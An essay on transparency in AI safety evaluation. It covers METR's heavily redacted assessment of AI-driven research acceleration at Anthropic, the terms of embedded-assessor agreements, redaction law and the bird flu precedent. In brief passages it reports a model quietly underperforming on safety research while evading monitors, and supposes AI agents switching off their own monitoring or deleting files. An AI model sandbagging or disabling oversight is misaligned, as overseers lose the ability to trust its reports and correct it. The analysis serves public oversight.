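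Some evidence from real work suggests that models hold back without saying so. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Doing a task badly is different from hiding a result, but either could leave a developer with an incomplete report that looks complete.

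A developer shouldn't necessarily ban its agents from withholding information, since posting a dangerous method in a widely read channel is also a bad decision. It could require an agent that leaves something out of a report to say so there, and to send the details to a named person authorized to read them. An agent that distrusts that person might still delete the file, so the developer should keep copies of research files where its agents can't delete them.

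## What withholding costs outside scrutiny

When a company withholds research, outsiders lose four things, and a disclosure that makes up for one loss may not make up for another. Suppose a developer announces that its monitor catches 94% of the harmful tasks testers try to get past it, but withholds everything else about the test.

- Outsiders can't check the conclusion. The testers may have been skilled attackers with a month to work, or two interns with a free afternoon.
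- Other developers can't copy the safeguard, even if their own monitors catch half as much.
- Common standards lack evidence. A regulator who wants to require a minimum catch rate doesn't know what rate is achievable, or whether two companies measure it in the same way.
- Nobody can judge the evaluators. If an outside group has vouched for the 94%, readers can't tell whether it looked hard or took the company's word.

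Publishing the test method would let outsiders check the figure and judge the evaluator without enabling rivals to build the monitor. Giving the design privately to one rival would let that rival copy the monitor but help almost nobody else.

### The case for publishing evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that companies and evaluators should publish the evidence behind their safety verdicts. She thinks it is premature to have outside evaluators verify companies' claims, as many people want, because most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a good benchmark score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. She would rather investigators produce new evidence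 and publish as much of it as they can.

Developers would then learn more from each other. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for them to copy it. Scientists outside the industry could also join the debate about standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain far less from speed than a company's employees do, so Cotra expects them to weigh speed against safety differently. Companies would also find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators if those evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods.

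Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it saw, but she thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. That distinction seems right, because honest experts often disagree about ambiguous data. She also concedes that no investigation can publish everything. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

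METR's February 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report shows why a verdict isn't enough. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and its summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

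Someone told only that METR agreed would have missed all of this. Even METR's check had limits. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Outsiders can learn a lot from a single published number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put that figure into several economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

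Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly challenged another Anthropic figure, a fourfold gain in productivity. It asked whether Anthropic meant that AI help was worth as much as having its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings, which the author thought very unlikely. Neither argument settles how productive Anthropic's staff are, but readers now know which assumptions the figures depend on.

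### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gave the public an important conclusion without most of the best evidence for it. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up research further, progress could become too fast for regulators or safety researchers to keep up.

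METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw data on individual stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

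METR compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Recent rate of progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
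| Benchmark index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. METR said the other figure, 1.4, might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%. If the effects of the different causes add up, and the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. If the overall rate is instead 1.3 times the old one and AI caused half of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.15 times, which would make AI a useful tool. If the overall rate has tripled and AI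 caused 80% of the increase, the figure is 2.6 times, and AI is already changing how fast the whole field could move.

### The redactions

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that could speed up its rivals. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so.

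METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR did publish the estimates from the benchmark index.

Algorithmic progress means getting more from the same computing power through better methods. Since METR ruled out faster growth in computing power, better methods are an obvious possible cause of the acceleration, but outsiders can't examine them. Whether the acceleration will continue depends on bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that it observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the public has an alarming conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it.

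METR added that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A second opinion is most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous, even if publication might not have settled anything. Cotra's argument applies most strongly here, because readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

Well-informed outsiders had underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. He thinks they should have expected one, because people inside the companies had been reporting it publicly. The criticism is fair, but the companies gain when people think their products are powerful, so sceptics had some reason to discount claims they couldn't check.

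METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers therefore know where bias might have entered, but they can't check METR's conclusions against the evidence to see whether it did.

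Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question, so even an unredacted report would not contain the answer.

Redactions on this scale seem to be unusual. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Anthropic also removed nothing from the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), although it could have vetoed the whole review. That review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's report, so it probably contained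 less that a rival could use. Still, the contrast is some evidence that Anthropic was protecting its research methods and not simply hiding bad news.

### Two versions of the August risk report

The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is harder to defend on those grounds. Anthropic published one version and gave METR a private one. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

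METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's safety policy, which refers to "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

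In Anthropic's defence, its central estimate was below two, it thought the true figure was probably lower, and one indicator doesn't determine the overall rate. The public sentence was consistent with the company's best guess, but it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accordingly reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Readers deciding whether to worry about the threshold also needed to know that the estimate was close to it.

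The risk of helping competitors is a poor reason for leaving out that uncertainty, because "close to two, and possibly above it" doesn't describe a method they could use. Anthropic also let METR publish an estimate of about two in November. It is unclear whether Anthropic chose the firmer wording deliberately or summarised its findings badly. Either way, outsiders couldn't have noticed the difference without METR, because they had only one of the two versions.

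### The exchange with Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious, but refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information.

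White said that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. METR had quoted only the second reason. White also said, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic considers this a trade-off and continues to assess it.

White did not explain how the company had weighed the two sides. In an earlier risk report on its 2025 models, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some text because publishing it would help people misuse AI, and other text because it would reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The public benefit should be large here, since the redacted material bears on how quickly AI may escape human supervision.

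Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case against publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still disclose it confidentially to a committee responsible for scrutiny. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

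On 5 December, Anthropic still had six days to answer. White had ruled out giving the committee the report at all, but in a letter written before Byrne offered to keep it confidential. White's reasons concern what competitors would do with the information, so Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse the second request, such as doubt that the committee could keep the report confidential.

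### Anthropic's reason at its strongest

Anthropic knows which parts of its research AI speeds up most, what still slows the work down and how much its methods have improved. Rivals with that knowledge could move their staff and computers to the most promising work and skip many failed experiments. If this raised each rival's pace from 1.4 to 1.6 times the old rate, each would gain an extra amount of progress per year that used to take about ten weeks. Publishing this information would also be strange two months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

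Cotra wants evidence to be public partly because competitors read each other's publications and learn from them. This is useful when they learn how to monitor a model, but they can also learn how to train one faster, which is harmful. Her argument is therefore much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about research speed, even though both matter for judging whether people might lose control of AI.

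Anthropic also allowed the most damaging conclusion to be published. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was developing AI about twice as fast while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. A company that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment would probably have stopped METR from publishing the estimate or never invited METR in. If developers could not redact anything, they might refuse such investigations, and the public would lose the conclusion as well as the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

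These are good reasons for keeping the details from other AI developers, but much weaker ones for keeping them from a parliamentary committee, which has no models to train. The remaining danger is a leak, which becomes more likely as more institutions receive copies. If each institution had a 2% chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak among 20 institutions would be about 33%. Anthropic could reasonably worry that other parliaments would ask for the same access, but it could limit the risk by giving the committee only the evidence that bears most on METR's conclusions.

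### What a confidential copy would cure

A confidential copy would repair some of the four losses better than others.

| Loss | Effect of giving the committee a confidential copy |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't check the conclusion | Partial cure: the committee could check it with expert help, but everyone else would have to trust the committee |
| Other developers can't copy a safeguard | No cure, because no developer would see the material |
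| Common standards lack evidence | Slight cure: lawmakers could learn whether a rule is needed, but could not show others the evidence for it |
| Nobody can judge the evaluators | Partial cure: the committee could compare METR's conclusions with what METR saw |

The committee would be most useful as a second reader whose interests differ from METR's. It doesn't depend on Anthropic for future access, and it gains nothing from defending METR's work. If it said the redacted evidence supported METR's estimate, outsiders would have better grounds for believing the estimate. But members of Parliament can't easily judge an estimate of algorithmic progress. They would need technical advisers whom both sides trusted to keep the material secret, and without them the committee's endorsement would add little. Those advisers would still face the same ambiguous evidence as METR.

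Other developers may lose little in this case. The redacted items seem to concern the speed of research more than ways of making models safe, so there may be few safeguards to copy. But a developer that wants to know whether AI is accelerating its own research would benefit from knowing which measures METR found informative. Anthropic could perhaps share the definitions of those measures and keep its own results secret, unless a definition reveals how the company trains its models.

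Those definitions matter most for common standards. White's letter mentions that Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Regulators could not enforce such a limit without an agreed way to measure the speed, and the benchmark index is too imprecise for that. METR's analyses of the index put Anthropic anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, so a company accused of breaking a limit of twice that rate could choose an analysis that cleared it. The redacted measures might be more precise, but other developers and independent scientists would have to examine them before anyone could write them into law, and they could not do so if only the committee may read the copy.

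## Redacted reports and access for trusted outsiders

Byrne asked Anthropic to let a few trusted outsiders see its research in full and give the public a redacted report, as a compromise between publishing the research and hiding it. Developers already make similar arrangements with evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the rest to evaluators, who share their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can with the public.

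An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer under an agreement with the company. How much the public learns from the assessor's work depends on the terms of that agreement.

### Four rights in one agreement

Companies tend to advertise the access they give outsiders, but access to evidence doesn't guarantee the right to publish conclusions about it. The company usually keeps the right to redact passages, and may also have the right to delay or veto the report.

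Suppose an assessor discovers that a developer's AI agents can switch off the system that monitors them. If the assessor has full access but may not publish, the developer can fix the flaw, but nobody else learns of it. If the assessor may publish but the developer may remove anything confidential, the public may read that the monitoring is inadequate without learning why. If the developer can delay the report for six months, it may have already replaced the monitor by the time the public reads about it.

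A company's promise not to veto a report is a weak safeguard on its own, because a company that can remove any non-public information has something close to a veto over the evidence. The assessor can still publish its verdict.

### What the agreements allow

The terms have changed quickly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and its assessors announced in November 2026. The table compares these two arrangements with two others from the months between them.

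| Arrangement | What the assessor could see | What it could publish | What the company could remove | Delay or veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | The full report, an internal review of it, sample data, written answers and staff interviews | Its own review, with a verdict on Anthropic's redactions | Passages of Anthropic's report | Some of METR's agreements before 2026 required company approval |
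| METR on four companies, early 2026 | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, and other non-public information | One report on the whole industry | Any non-public information about that company | No approval of the report, but a right to leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Employee-like access | Its assessments, and whether redactions affected them | Any non-public information | No veto |
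| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and talks with researchers | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Neither appears in Apollo's summary of the terms |

The arrangement worked well in the 2025 review. Anthropic made fairly small cuts to its risk report, covering its training methods, its filtering of training data, the differences between successive models and the state of its internal research. It marked where each cut occurred. METR read both versions and judged the cuts reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarize the removed material on how Claude Opus 4 differed in ability from two related models. Anthropic then added some details to the public version.

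Private comments also improved the risk report, but the public never saw the full list of weaknesses that METR first found. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, after Anthropic had dealt with some of the original issues and METR had added a few new ones.

For the early-2026 report on four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

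Any company in METR's assessment could have left silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its information. This could make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, two have alarming results, and one of those two leaves. The public report then covers nine companies, only one with alarming results, and readers don't know that a tenth took part. METR probably needed to offer this right to get competitors to join an untested process. Once the process is established, a company that leaves should at least have to let the assessor disclose that it left.

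Anthropic's October 2026 terms were more generous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

The right to redact mattered more than the lack of a veto. EconoTimes described it as covering "certain sensitive findings", but in the assessment that METR published three weeks later, it extended to any non-public information and left readers without most of the best evidence. Anthropic could also still have vetoed a review that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days after the October announcement, because it had engaged them before the new policy.

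OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the evaluation, they get access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz considers them good choices but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs.

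Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most carefully drafted terms on redaction. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind its conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects those conclusions. OpenAI can't have a finding cut simply because it is unfavourable, a rule that resembles the ban in Obama's order on classifying information to hide embarrassment. Both rules are weak because an unfavourable finding usually rests on some confidential detail, which can be given as the reason for withholding it.

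Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule makes sense because an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong or guessing. But informal conversations are one of the main advantages of working inside a company, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over what the public learns from them. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, which is a useful protection if Apollo is willing to use it.

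### The negotiations over publication

These terms followed a dispute over who would control the reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals.

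According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days after the Reuters report. METR had worked with Anthropic for more than a year, so Anthropic could give it more freedom while still requiring new evaluators to get their reports approved.

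The report describes bargaining positions, and companies often open by asking for more than they expect to get. But both companies kept a right to redact in the agreements that followed, which is consistent with the report. Amodei's promise covered only "key findings". Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, so the company can say it kept that promise while removing much of the evidence.

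Two other proposals could have done more damage than redaction. One was to have company employees observe the assessors. Staff would probably be less candid with an assessor if a colleague was listening, and nobody reading the final report could tell what staff had held back. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but if it applied to whole organisations, the public would lose comparisons between companies. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies don't seem to have adopted that broader ban.

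A third person described a more basic difficulty to Reuters. The information an assessor needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information the company regards as crucial intellectual property, so the two will argue about redactions even when both act in good faith.

### What a redaction statement can tell readers

METR now begins its reports with a redaction statement, in which it explains what rights the company had and whether redactions affected METR's conclusions. The statements so far range from the clean one by Jurkovic and colleagues to the severe one in the November assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues also said that they had changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

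These statements help readers decide how far to trust a report. Readers can check the reasoning themselves unless the conclusions depend on redacted evidence, in which case they must rely on METR's judgment of material they can't see. An evaluator can also list what is missing. In an online comment about METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato said that METR had removed details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He added that these removals hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone.

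However, the evaluator decides what counts as important. METR admits that this judgment was subjective for its report on four companies, and that the statement did not mention "a number of interesting pieces of color" that the companies removed. Redacted information could also change a reader's mind without changing the evaluator's conclusion. Suppose an evaluator calls any risk below 5% "low", and the published evidence suggests a risk of 1%. If a redacted incident would raise the estimate to 4%, the evaluator can truthfully report that its conclusion is unaffected, even though the estimated risk is four times what readers think.

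Some redactions are also hard to describe without revealing the secret, as METR found in November. No statement can cover evidence the company never showed the evaluator, unless the evaluator knows it exists.

Whether a redaction affects the conclusions does not settle whether it is justified. In its 2025 review, METR therefore assessed four things: the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they were material to its disagreements with Anthropic. METR (2026) used the same criteria for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This is much more useful than only stating whether the conclusions depend on redacted material, because someone outside the company also examines its reasons. It would be better still if someone outside the agreement could overrule a bad redaction.

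### Legal rules on redaction

The law regulates what developers may remove from their own safety documents but mostly does not regulate their agreements with assessors. The main rules differ in who may see the full text.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
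| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | Close to California's | Keeping safeguards effective and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation to readers | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those grounds allow | Close to California's | No comparable duty |
| Full text | The developer keeps it for five years | Close to California's | The EU's AI Office receives it, unless national security law prevents this |

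SB 53 applies these rules to the documents it requires developers to publish, including reports on new models and, for the largest developers, a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A redaction must be necessary to protect one of the listed interests. The list doesn't include embarrassment or the risk of speeding up competitors, so a developer worried about that risk would have to justify the redaction on grounds of trade secrets or public safety.

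A developer might be able to satisfy the duty to explain redactions with one sentence covering the whole document. The federal Freedom of Information Act is stricter, because it normally requires an agency to show, where the text is missing, how much it removed and under which exemption. Anthropic marked its cuts individually in the 2025 risk report, so marking each cut is practical for an AI developer.

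SB 53's requirement to keep the full text for five years may prove more valuable. Developers have a reason to redact carefully if they know an investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions. But the law doesn't require any outsider to compare them routinely. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but would first need some reason to suspect one.

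New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The version originally passed gave the state's attorney general access to developers' safety protocols with almost no redactions. The 2026 amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, which makes compliance simpler for companies subject to both laws, but the two laws now share most of the same gaps.

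The EU code takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies that sign it give their safety frameworks and their reports on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. A European official can check whether the public version leaves out something important, which a Californian reader can't do. But the official must keep the material confidential, so the public still has to rely on the official's judgment.

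None of these rules clearly covers the cuts that Anthropic made to METR's November assessment. SB 53 regulates documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, but METR itself published that assessment under a private agreement. A simple reform would apply the same duties to any safety assessment that a developer has the right to redact. The developer would have to give a permitted reason for each cut and keep the removed text.

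### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish dangerous research in redacted form failed because nobody could find a workable way to share the redacted details. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

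In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government was to arrange for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the full papers. Both journals delayed publication, although the board's advice was not binding.

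More than a small, known group needed the details, because health workers in any country with infected poultry might want to check virus samples for the mutations that the two teams had found. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, what they could tell their colleagues and what would happen if one of them leaked the papers. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws created further obstacles in the United States. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that no system for restricted access could be ready soon and preferred full publication after a delay.

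The board reversed itself at the end of March. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The lack of a sharing system was only one reason for the reversal. The authors had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts suggested. The board also heard more about how the results could help health workers watch for dangerous strains. The case shows that a redacted paper is a poor compromise if the people who need the missing part can't get it. It doesn't prove that redaction was wrong in principle, since a third of the board's members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

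AI assessments are easier in this respect. Anthropic had to share its evidence with only a handful of METR staff, whom it could identify and bind by contract. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

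A flaw in a safeguard that hundreds of companies use would be much more like bird flu. Every company that runs the safeguard would need the details, including small ones that nobody has vetted, and some would be careless. A developer that plans to publish a redacted warning should first work out who needs the full version and how they will get it. If it can't, it may be better to delay briefly and then publish in full, as the experts in Geneva decided, especially if engineers can fix the flaw in the meantime.

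### Assessors who depend on access

An assessor that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to soften its reports. In its report on four companies, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected both the design of the assessment and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company does.

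Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good practice. But METR might apply a higher standard to criticism than to praise, and readers can't see which claims it dropped. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify. If one company monitors its agents far less carefully than the others, that is among the most useful things an industry-wide report could tell the public.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would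 probably require METR to recuse itself.

The criticism is right about authority, but METR's later work suggests that it goes too far. In November METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. A captured assessor would be unlikely to have done either. But a few critical reports can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a company's most important product. The relationship hasn't yet been tested that severely, because in most of the cases so far the assessor and the company have agreed that the immediate risk was low.

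Money can create dependence too. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's position at OpenAI fits that standard poorly. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire will also write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may be excellent for safety, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

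Critics and evaluators have proposed several safeguards. In September 2026 a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, set conditions that companies should meet before embedding evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public, which would spare assessors from bargaining for each document. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to spot a report that is too lenient. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that tests should be repeatable, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators have less room to flatter a company if another group can rerun their tests.

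Most of these safeguards make lenient assessments easier to detect, but assessors still have a reason to be lenient because the company chooses them and can decline to invite them back. A regulator could instead choose assessors from an approved list, guarantee them a fixed term, and pay them from a common fund that the companies finance. An assessor that published a damaging report would then keep its access and income. Companies would object to people they hadn't chosen reading their most valuable secrets, and a regulator might choose badly. But banks accept supervisors they didn't choose, and Amodei's comparison only holds if AI developers do the same.

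## Scheduled declassification by date or event

Assessors see withheld material early, but everyone else has to wait until the secrecy ends, and developers often don't say when that will be. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, gave no date or event for publishing their cryptographic methods. Under scheduled declassification, whoever restricts a piece of information decides at the same time when the restriction will end.

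Classification can end on a set date, such as 1 June 2027, or after a set event, such as engineers fixing the flaw that the information describes. A date is easy to check, but the person choosing it has to guess how long the danger will last. An event follows the danger more closely, so if engineers fix the flaw in three weeks, the secrecy ends then too. But the event may never happen, and the developer often controls whether it does.

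### How American officials set an end date

Under Obama's order, an official who classifies information chooses a date or event for its release, with a default of ten years and a usual maximum of 25. The date on the generator memo in the earlier example was a forecast of when the faulty software would be replaced. If the contractor had run late, the memo could have become public while the flaw was still there. The official could have avoided this by writing "when the last base has the new software".

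The automatic release of historical records at 25 years applies "whether or not the records have been reviewed", but agencies can exempt specific information on nine grounds, which include human sources, weapons of mass destruction, codes and serious harm to foreign relations. To classify a fact, an official needs only a reasonable expectation of damage, but to exempt it at 25 years, the agency must "clearly and demonstrably" expect a listed harm. Several grounds cover only things that still matter, such as war plans that remain in effect or current vulnerabilities. Most exempted records must come out after 50 years, and a further exemption can take some to 75.

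These exemptions were meant for old secrets that stayed sensitive unusually long, but they can also lengthen secrecy for new records from the first day. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) explains that an agency may, with the appeals panel's approval, write an exemption into a classification guide while the information is in active use. Staff who follow the guide then apply the exemption to new records, which can stay secret for up to 50 years.

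### How classifiers avoided earlier schedules

Earlier presidents set much shorter periods. Nixon's 1972 order declassified Top Secret information after ten years, Secret after eight and Confidential after six, with exceptions. Carter's 1978 order set six years for all three levels, also with exceptions.

Officials mostly used the exceptions. GAO's *Classified Information* (1993) reports that they applied the six-year period less than 10% of the time and chose an extension to 20 years in about two-thirds of cases. For the rest, they invented a "review in six years", which the order didn't authorise and reviewers struggled to carry out.

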